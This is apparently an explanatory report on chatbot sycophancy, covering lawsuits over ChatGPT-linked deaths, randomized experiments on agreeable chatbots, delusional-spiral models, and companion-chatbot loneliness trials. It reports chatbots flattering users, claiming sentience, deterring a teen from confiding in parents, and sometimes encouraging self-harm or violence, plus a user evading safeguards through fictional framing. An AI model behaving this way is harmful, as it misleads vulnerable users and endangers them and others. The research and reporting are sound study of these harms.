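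In its November 2025 response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored him when he reached out. OpenAI added that he had found information elsewhere, got around its safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character, and broken its terms of use.

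The argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts bears on causation, and a court will have to take it seriously. It is a weaker defence of the design, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach some who are already at risk. The 100 referrals don't resolve much either, because a chatbot can give a helpline number and undermine that advice in its next message. The Raines accept that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to get help, but say it also talked him out of confiding in his parents.

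### The coordinated cases in California

More families and former users sued in the following months. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to manage twelve of the cases together, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The petition, filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), includes sycophancy as part of the alleged defect. It accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to foster dependency through stored personal details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability, a push for longer conversations and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, describes the common question in its *Case Update* as whether GPT-4o is a defective product.

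OpenAI answers in its filings that ChatGPT is "a software-based service", not a product, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The distinction matters because strict liability, which applies to products, doesn't require proof that the company was careless. Judge Conway accepted in the Character.AI case that an app can be a product as far as its design is concerned, but she was a federal judge in Florida, so her ruling doesn't bind a California court. One California state judge has dismissed a design claim against Facebook on the ground that Facebook was more like a service.

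According to National Law Review, another difficulty is that plaintiffs in design cases often have to show what the company could have done differently, but nobody can trace a particular reply from a language model to a particular line of code. The article quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, on how little developers understand about why a model chooses certain words.

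For sycophancy, this difficulty is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI could not explain every flattering sentence that GPT-4o wrote in April 2025, but it could name training changes that had probably made such sentences more common, and it could restore a less flattering version within a day. Those facts would strongly support a claim by someone harmed during the few days the update was live. Other plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI could also have made the ordinary GPT-4o less sycophantic, and that this would have prevented the harm.

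Emily Lyons sued OpenAI in federal court in December 2025 over a murder-suicide, claiming that ChatGPT's design had fed a mentally ill man's delusions. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the suit because of a similar one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the state case might not resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only that the two cases could proceed at the same time.

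The state cases have moved slowly. Murphy's order paused them until a new judge took over, and in August 2026 that judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as still a central question.

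In one of the newest cases, Charbel Habib, an engineer from Lebanon, sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced bleak ideas that the boy had not raised and made death sound romantic. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, Habib said ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that a character like his was bound to suffer. The alleged conversations about suicide began in late March 2026, more than a month after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, retiring one agreeable model did not solve the problem, and part of the problem was a chatbot introducing bleak ideas, whereas the usual complaint is that chatbots agree with the user's own.

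### The state suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states had coordinated. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts could consider many of the same claims.

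The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failure to discourage suicide. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Sycophancy is a smaller part of their case. They cite it, along with the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

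A state that sues over deceptive claims avoids some of the obstacles the families face, because it can concentrate on what the company told the public and whether it was true, and may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. The claim about motive looks harder to prove. OpenAI has acknowledged that it looks at usage patterns, among other things, when it tests a new model on users, and that it released the April update because its tests suggested that people liked it. This shows that the company gave too much weight to approval, but not that anyone wanted users to become dependent, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days despite the favorable tests. Internal documents might support or undermine the states' account.

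Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety and point out that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. In August 2025, after the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would give parents a way to monitor their children's use of ChatGPT. Protections for children would address a good part of these complaints if they work, but they wouldn't help adults whose chatbots agree with them too much.

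## Experiments on how agreement changes users' judgment

The lawsuits over ChatGPT and Character.AI depend on how chatbots affected particular people, which no court has yet decided. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether people randomly assigned an agreeable chatbot think differently afterward from people assigned another kind.

The best-known of these experiments appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng and colleagues, who had earlier proposed the idea of social sycophancy, measured how often chatbots side with their users and then tested how this affects people.

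### How often chatbots side with the user

They tested eleven models that were available by mid-2025, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini. (Their GPT-4o was an ordinary version from November 2024, not the flattering update of April 2025.) Each model answered three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered.
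- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had blamed.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

On the Reddit quarrels, the models only had to give a verdict. For the other two sets, GPT-4o judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers left out replies that took no explicit position and calculated

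endorsement rate = replies that endorse the action / (replies that endorse it + replies that reject it).

| Messages | Models' average rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Quarrels where Reddit blamed the writer | 51% | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts |
| Statements about harmful acts | 47% | Not measured |

The requests for advice are the most informative because they compare models and people on the same questions. On the quarrels, a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time, so the 51% could reflect poor judgment as well as flattery. The average for harmful acts combines approval rates that ranged from 22% to 71% across models.

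### Where "49% more often" comes from

Cheng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, a figure Fortune (2026) repeated. It appears to be the average of three percentage-point gaps of 48, 51 and 47, which comes to 48.7. The third number is the models' own rate, since there was no human rate to subtract.

"49% more often" would normally mean that the models endorsed an action 149 times for every 100 times humans did. On the requests for advice, they did so about 223 times for every 100, so the 49% figure understates the difference in the only direct comparison. No such percentage can be calculated for the quarrels, because the human rate is zero. The Decoder correctly reported from the paper's chart that the models scored between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human rate of 39%.

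The excluded replies, in which the judge found no explicit position, made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies to the requests for advice and about 68% of the human ones. An earlier preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives the counts needed to calculate rates for all replies. The models explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 25% of replies, compared with 12% for humans, and explicitly rejected it in only 3%, compared with 19% for humans. The difference was therefore larger for rejection than for endorsement.

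The human answers may also have been unusually harsh. They came from columnists and from popular Reddit comments, and Reddit users often reward bluntness. One commenter told an advice-seeker, "You're deluded." A friend would probably have been gentler. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid raters' judgments of the quarrels instead of Reddit's. But in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their reply to a letter about the paper, they accept that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point". People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect a different amount of agreement in each role.

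### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, and published their plans for the analysis in advance.

In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit. In one, a man spending Christmas at the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier tells his parents there that his wife is pregnant. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Some participants read a reply saying they were in the wrong and could have waited. Others read that they had handled it as cautiously as possible and shouldn't feel guilty. Everyone then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions about making amends asked whether they should apologize, do something to improve the situation, or change something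 about themselves.

In the third experiment, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Typical cases involved leaving a sibling out of a party or seeing an ex without telling a partner. The chatbot was GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions also had instructions to be polite and empathic.

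The table compares people who got agreement with people who got disapproval:

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

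The percentages are changes in the average score, so they don't mean that 62% more people thought they were right. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people know much more about their own lives than about a stranger's and had already made up their minds. But the experiment on real quarrels was also the most realistic, and even there one short conversation moved people's view of their own conduct by a full point on a seven-point scale.

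The messages that participants wrote showed the same effect. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. The agreeing chatbot also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, and fewer than 10% of its messages encouraged the user to consider that person's point of view. This may partly explain the effect, since it is hard to feel sorry for someone the conversation leaves out.

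Participants still preferred the agreeing replies, even though these made people less willing to apologize. They rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the source more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Approval like this probably helped make OpenAI's April 2025 update sycophantic.

### Tone and labels

Making a chatbot sound less like a friend may not solve the problem. The first experiment gave half the participants replies in a neutral, machine-like style and the other half replies that opened with "Hey there" and sounded like a close friend. Whether the reply agreed with participants affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but its tone made no detectable difference to either.

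This suggests that a friendly reply can tell people they were wrong and have about the same effect as a cold one, which is good news for anyone who wants a warm and honest companion. A friendly tone may also help with trust. People rated the agreeing reply about 0.6 points higher for moral trust (belief in its integrity) when the replies sounded like a machine, but this advantage disappeared when they sounded like a friend. That is one result among many comparisons, and the margin of error is wide, so a company would need to repeat it before relying on it.

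The second experiment tested a label. Some participants believed that a reply came from another person and some that it came from an AI, though AI had in fact generated all of them. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice was worse, but its agreement influenced them just as much. This matters for rules that require a chatbot to disclose that it is artificial. Disclosure may prevent people from believing that they are talking to a human, but it doesn't seem to protect them from flattery. (The label only identified the source. It did not warn anyone that AI tends to take the user's side.)

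Participants who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected. Similar shares of people described the agreeing chatbot (7%) and the disapproving chatbot (8%) as fair or unbiased, although the researchers had told both chatbots what to conclude before the conversation began.

### What these experiments leave open

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng credits the experiments with establishing a causal link between how companies train models and how people behave afterwards. The experiments are solid evidence of an effect on people's judgments, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. They are weaker evidence of an effect on behaviour, because participants only reported what they intended to do and nobody checked whether they later apologized. People often fail to carry out good intentions, and an angry person may calm down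 and apologize anyway.

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from the chatbot that told people they were wrong. They had a good reason to leave out a neutral chatbot, since people tended to read neutral replies as approval. But without one, we can't tell how far agreement moved people from what they would have thought without any advice.

A drop in willingness to apologize isn't always bad, either. For the live chats, the researchers chose quarrels in which reasonable people could take either side, so some participants were presumably in the right. Someone who always apologizes first, even to a partner who treats them badly, might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong. The experiment shows that a chatbot can push people either way regardless of the facts, which is worrying even if some participants owed no apology.

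The participants were also talking to a general model they had only just started using. A Replika user who has confided in the same character for two years might trust its judgment far more, or might have learned to ignore its compliments. All the participants were American, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about when to apologize.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

A single conversation can't show how repeated support of this kind affects people. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 American adults, including one that lasted three weeks. The experiments compared an agreeing chatbot with one that offered several perspectives without taking a side, both running on GPT-4o.

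In the first experiment, 228 people said what they wanted when they needed advice. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from friends and family than from AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. Those who got the agreeing chatbot felt more understood and appreciated, but didn't find it more informative. So the agreeing chatbot gave people more of what they normally look for in friends and family.

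In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would usually ask for advice, then discussed their problem with a chatbot. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough, so some of them might never raise it with a friend.

The fourth experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. One group used no chatbot for the study. The others had four conversations a week with an agreeing, neutral or challenging one, mostly about things they were doing or considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The agreeing and neutral groups differed in several ways:

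- **Where people turn for advice.** Both groups still leaned towards friends and family, but the agreeing group's preference for them was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. By the end, these people were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot.
- **Feeling understood.** In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the agreeing group the difference was only 0.13.
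- **Satisfaction with human contact.** The agreeing group rated its real-life social interactions 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

People in the agreeing group did not spend less time with others, and their friends presumably hadn't changed. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raised people's standard for everyone else. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation, since the drop in satisfaction went along with the shrinking difference in how understood people felt. But it can't prove that one caused the other, because the researchers didn't assign people to feel more or less understood.

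These effects are small. The difference in satisfaction is about 0.2 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the agreeing chatbot would be the less satisfied of the two about 56% of the time. The researchers had also listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main one, so it needs repeating. Several main measures did not change. The agreeing chatbot didn't make people less humble about their opinions or lead them to feel less understood by other people, and it had no clear effect on whether they thought themselves better than average. Nobody knows whether the effects would grow over a year or fade as people got bored. (Longer trials of loneliness and dependence are the subject of the next section.)

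In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that talking once to the agreeing chatbot about a quarrel did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral one. This makes it more plausible that some of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from disapproval. But the two results don't contradict each other, because someone can feel more justified without blaming anyone else, and people may have taken the neutral chatbot's replies as mild approval.

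### Why most people chose the agreeable chatbot

In their last experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One was agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing one, compared with the roughly one third expected if people had no preference.

People who chose the agreeable chatbot were more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that their chatbot understood them best, and they found it easier to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective. People seem to have noticed the difference, and many wanted understanding more than objectivity. That is reasonable after a bad day, but it means a company can't rely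 on users to choose the more candid chatbot when offered both.

The researchers created the neutral chatbot by adding a second step that removed both validating and affirming language from its replies. Participants therefore had no option that warmly acknowledged their feelings and then told them they had made a mistake, so the results don't show that people need to hear that they are right. Many participants might have liked a candid chatbot of that kind, and it is the one a developer of honest companions would most want to test.

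### How agreement can build a false belief

After long conversations with chatbots, some people have developed beliefs far more extreme than overconfidence about a quarrel, such as that they have discovered a new law of physics. This process is often called delusional spiraling. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

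Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that a chatbot's constant agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from what they hear.

The basic idea needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that her new theory of gravity is right. She describes it to a chatbot, which calls it promising. She assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to write this about a correct theory as about a wrong one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in response to evidence, then tells her to double the odds:

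new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the theory is right / chance of this reply if it is wrong)

She starts at odds of 1 to 99. If she gets seven supportive replies and treats each as fresh evidence, her odds become 128 to 99. Her belief rises like this:

1% → 2% → 4% → 7% → 14% → 24% → 39% → 56%

Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumed that the replies depended on whether the theory was right. If the chatbot would have praised the theory either way, its replies should not have moved her estimate from 1%.

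The full model adds a feedback loop. A user and a chatbot discuss a claim that is either true or false, and the user initially gives it a 50% chance of being true. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one tells the user whatever best supports the opinion they have just stated, even if it has to make something up. The user then becomes more confident, is more likely to state the same opinion in the next round, and gets more support for it. The chatbot doesn't favour either side, so a user who happens to lean towards the truth becomes more confident in it.

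Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% of its replies, and in half the conversations when it was always sycophantic. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled simulated users, but less often, so the agreement itself caused some of the false beliefs.

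### Why facts and warnings only partly help

In the simulations, stopping the chatbot from making things up helped, but a chatbot that reported only true evidence could still mislead people by choosing which evidence to report. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing to the false answer. The chatbot has two pieces to choose from, so the chance that at least one points that way is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. A user who leans towards the false answer can therefore hear true facts in its favour most of the time, even though most of the facts are against it.

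Another remedy is to warn people. Suppose the woman with the theory learns that half of the chatbot's replies are automatic praise and half are honest. An honest reply supports a correct theory two times in three and a wrong one one time in three. She should therefore expect praise 83% of the time if she is right and 67% of the time if she is wrong. Each compliment should multiply her odds of being right by only 1.25, so after seven compliments her belief should be about 5%, rather than the 56% she would reach by treating them all as honest.

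The warning has helped her a great deal, but the praise can still sway her. She knows that some of it is empty but not which replies, and it would be unreasonable for her to ignore a source that is honest half the time. After 22 compliments in a row, her confidence in her theory would pass 56%. She would be very unlikely to reach that point if the theory were wrong, because the chatbot would object about one time in three and each objection would halve her odds. But with enough users, a few whose theories are wrong will reach it by chance.

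In the simulations, warned users did not know how sycophantic the chatbot was and had to work it out during the conversation. They were badly misled much less often than unwarned users, but when 10% to 50% of the sycophantic chatbot's replies were flattery, they were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became so obvious that they stopped believing it, so a moderately sycophantic chatbot was more dangerous to them than a highly sycophantic one. Selective facts also misled warned users more than invented ones did, probably because they are harder to recognize as flattery.

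The remaining risk is small for a perfect reasoner. Probability theory implies that warned users who start out 50% sure of a false claim can become 99% sure of it in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they had thought possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the remaining increases are small, but point out that even a very low rate of harm can affect many people when a product has a billion users.

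Real people don't reason perfectly, so a warning will probably help them less than it helps the user in the model. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral. But the user in the model talks only to the chatbot for 100 rounds, while most people can show their theory to a friend or look it up, and one honest objection from outside could outweigh many compliments. The model best fits people who have stopped talking to others, who are also the most likely to rely on a companion chatbot.

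*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same feedback loop in simulated conversations. (Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.) One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee whose team had not invited them to lunch, another played the chatbot, and a third rated how paranoid each message was. Across 300 conversations, more paranoia in the employee's messages predicted more in the chatbot's next reply, and more paranoia in the chatbot's replies predicted more in the employee's next message.

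The simulation by Dohnány and colleagues is much weaker evidence about people than a real experiment would be, because no human took part and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They acknowledge that software can't tell us much about how human minds work, and they call many of their proposals speculative. The simulation does show that a chatbot can pick up a user's suspicions and repeat them in a slightly stronger form.

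### Chat logs from people who reported harm

The best evidence about real delusional spirals comes from chat logs that people handed over. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users, one of whom had died by suicide. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and about 12% were with GPT-5.

These 19 people are not typical users. The researchers advertised for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and got other logs through the Human Line Project, a support group. They then excluded logs without signs of delusion. So the study can show what a spiral looks like, but not how common spirals are.

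A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. In one part of the paper they report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and in another part, more than 80%. The chatbots attached great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

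The overall rate probably makes the chatbots look worse than they were, because one of the most common labels was for summarizing what the user had just written to show understanding. Good therapists do this constantly, and it isn't a form of agreement. The labels also matched the researchers' own judgment only about 78% of the time. The messages about the user's grand importance are much harder to excuse.

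Many of the chatbots' false statements were about themselves. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. One person started out using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters. Role-play creates the same risk on Character.AI, but this person was using a general assistant.

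Conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues describe this as a correlation, but in their conclusion they make the stronger claim that such themes "promoted" very long conversations.

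The researchers checked every message that seemed to express suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed that 69 were suicidal. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. In response to the 82 messages about violence, they discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in a third. (One passage in the paper gives 17% as the rate of encouragement, apparently by mistake.) One man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, then told him that if he still wanted to "burn them", he should do it with her beside him. Like Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika, it supported the user's plan without considering the people he wanted to hurt.

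The study has no comparison group. The *Science* tests suggest that ordinary users also get a lot of agreement, and most of them don't come to believe they are prophets. To find out what made the difference for these 19 people, researchers would need logs from others who used the same chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. The companies have those logs, and Moore and colleagues have asked them to share anonymized records with independent researchers, including conversations that looked worrying but led to no harm.

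## Trials of companion chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Most of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied came forward because they felt a chatbot had harmed them. Other users say a chatbot kept them alive. We can't tell from either group how companion chatbots affect people in general, so researchers have also run larger surveys and randomized trials. The results seem to conflict, largely because the studies measured loneliness after different lengths of time and compared the chatbots with different alternatives.

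### The students who credited Replika

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Without being asked about suicide, thirty of them wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting it. One wrote that, on at least one occasion, the chatbot had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

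Many others described smaller benefits. About half of the students valued Replika as a friend who was always available, didn't judge them or was good to talk to. About 18% said it had helped them in the way a therapist might, and 24% described changes in their lives, such as coping better with stress in a relationship. Overall, 63% reported at least one benefit.

The survey also provides evidence on whether companion chatbots displace human contact (the displacement hypothesis) or encourage it (the stimulation hypothesis). Among the students other than the 30 who mentioned suicide, 23% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced them, and 69% didn't say either way.

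The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell how these students would have fared without the app. About 90% of them were lonely, compared with 53% of American students in another survey. They may have turned to Replika because they were lonely, or using it may have made them lonelier, and Maples and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which came first. People who quit the app within a month, perhaps because it upset them, couldn't take part.

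The 30 students are the best source on what they were thinking at the time, but they can't know what they would have done without the chatbot. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites the result as 3% of "Replika users", which is too broad because the survey covered only students who had stayed with the app. The true share among those students could be higher than 3%, since nobody asked them about suicide directly.

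Replika has also changed since the survey in late 2021, when the app included dialogues by clinical psychologists and referred people who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. That December, Jaswant Singh Chail was telling his Replika about his plan to kill the Queen. So the same version of the app, or a very similar one, may have stopped some users from killing themselves while encouraging Chail to carry out his plan.

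Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI funded the work, according to a later *Author Correction*. The researchers emailed students from a list of Replika users that presumably came from the company.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

To find out whether a chatbot can reduce loneliness, researchers need to assign people to use one. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues did this in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), after two studies of existing users.

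In the first, they searched 3,201 conversations from the old chatbot app Cleverbot. People openly mentioned being lonely in about 5% of them, and those conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the rest. A company that judges its product by conversation length would therefore treat these longer conversations with lonely users as a sign of success.

In the second, they looked at reviews in Apple's App Store. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave the app 4.7 stars on average, and the others gave it 4.0. This suggests that lonely people like Replika, but people who felt worse may have deleted the app without writing a review.

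The main experiment randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI they believed was human. The companion, "Jessie", ran on a version of GPT-3 with instructions to be creative and very talkative. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after.

Chatting with the chatbot Jessie reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with a person did, and more than watching YouTube. People had also underestimated how much it would help, which matters if lonely people therefore avoid something that could comfort them.

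The human partner in this comparison was another online worker, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can match 15 minutes with a stranger, a much lower standard than time with a friend. If the researchers couldn't find someone a human partner within a minute, they moved that person to the group with the disguised AI, so assignment to those two groups wasn't fully random. They also excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited, most of whom had misunderstood a question about the survey itself. The results were similar when they included them.

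Asking people about loneliness before and after a chat may also reveal to them what the researchers hope to find. To avoid this, De Freitas and colleagues asked only afterwards in their last study, and the companion still reduced loneliness. In another study, the benefit continued throughout a week of use.

They also compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a basic chatbot. Feeling heard explained more of the fall in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. But people can feel heard because a listener understands them or because it takes their side, and other experiments have found that agreement makes people feel more understood. We therefore can't tell whether a companion that sometimes disagreed would comfort people as much.

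Harvard Business School paid for part of the research, and De Freitas and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest. They got the idea from an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors, who said that people used the app because they were lonely and that it helped.

### What the questionnaires measure

"Loneliness" can mean how someone feels at the moment or how connected they have felt over months. The studies measure these with different questionnaires, and both kinds can give misleading results.

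| What researchers want to know | What people answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness now | Whether they feel lonely or left out at this moment | The feeling may return an hour later |
| Loneliness in general | How often they lack company or feel isolated | People may count a chatbot as company |
| Mood | How pleasant and how energetic they feel right now | A good joke can raise it |
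| Wellbeing, depression and anxiety | How they have felt lately, often over the past two weeks | Exams and break-ups can hide the effect of a chatbot |
| Social contact | How many friends and relatives they see, confide in or could ask for help | It misses whether the time together has become less enjoyable |
| Dependence | Whether they miss the chatbot, rely on it or use it in ways that cause problems | Fondness can look like dependence |

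Most of the students in the study by Maples and colleagues were lonely, yet 90% reported medium or high social support. Perhaps they had people around them and still felt alone. But some may have been thinking of Replika when they answered, and Maples and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could have made people feel more supported. If so, a companion chatbot can raise a score meant to measure help from other people.

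Dependence is the hardest to measure. Missing a chatbot is different from needing it so much that the need causes distress or the chatbot replaces other support. One trial measured reliance partly by whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice. Someone who had followed a good tip about sleep would score higher on that question, even though following it isn't a sign of a problem.

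### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and together exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Seven of the eleven researchers were at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or a free choice of topic. They then measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use of AI.

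None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although the March 2025 version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported some differences between conditions. The trial compared ways of using ChatGPT, and the differences between them didn't seem to matter much over four weeks. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether ChatGPT itself made people more or less lonely.

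The researchers found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures, whichever condition they were in. This doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily. Heavy users may have been different from the rest or having a harder month.

Suppose that half of the participants have a good month and would finish it with a loneliness score of 2.0, where higher is worse. The others go through a break-up and would finish with 3.0. The first group chats for 5 minutes a day and the second for 20. Suppose also that chatting really helps, lowering the score by 0.1 for every 5 minutes a day:

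good month: 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9

bad month: 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6

In this invented example, heavy users end up lonelier than light users, even though the chatbot helped them four times as much. The same could happen in any study that lets people choose how much to chat. Asking people how lonely they are at the start would only partly solve this, because someone may go through a break-up in the second week.

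It is also plausible that using a chatbot makes people lonelier. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening has less time to see friends and may lose touch with them. Both explanations could also be true of the same person, who starts chatting because of loneliness and then stops making plans with friends.

Companies can use the correlation even without knowing its cause. A user who suddenly starts chatting for hours is more likely than others to be struggling, so it makes sense to check on them.

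### A companion against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or, as a control, play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Princeton University and the US National Science Foundation funded the trial.

The companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. This is weak evidence that companions don't displace human relationships, at least for people who chat for about ten minutes a day, but it doesn't support the idea that a companion improves someone's social life.

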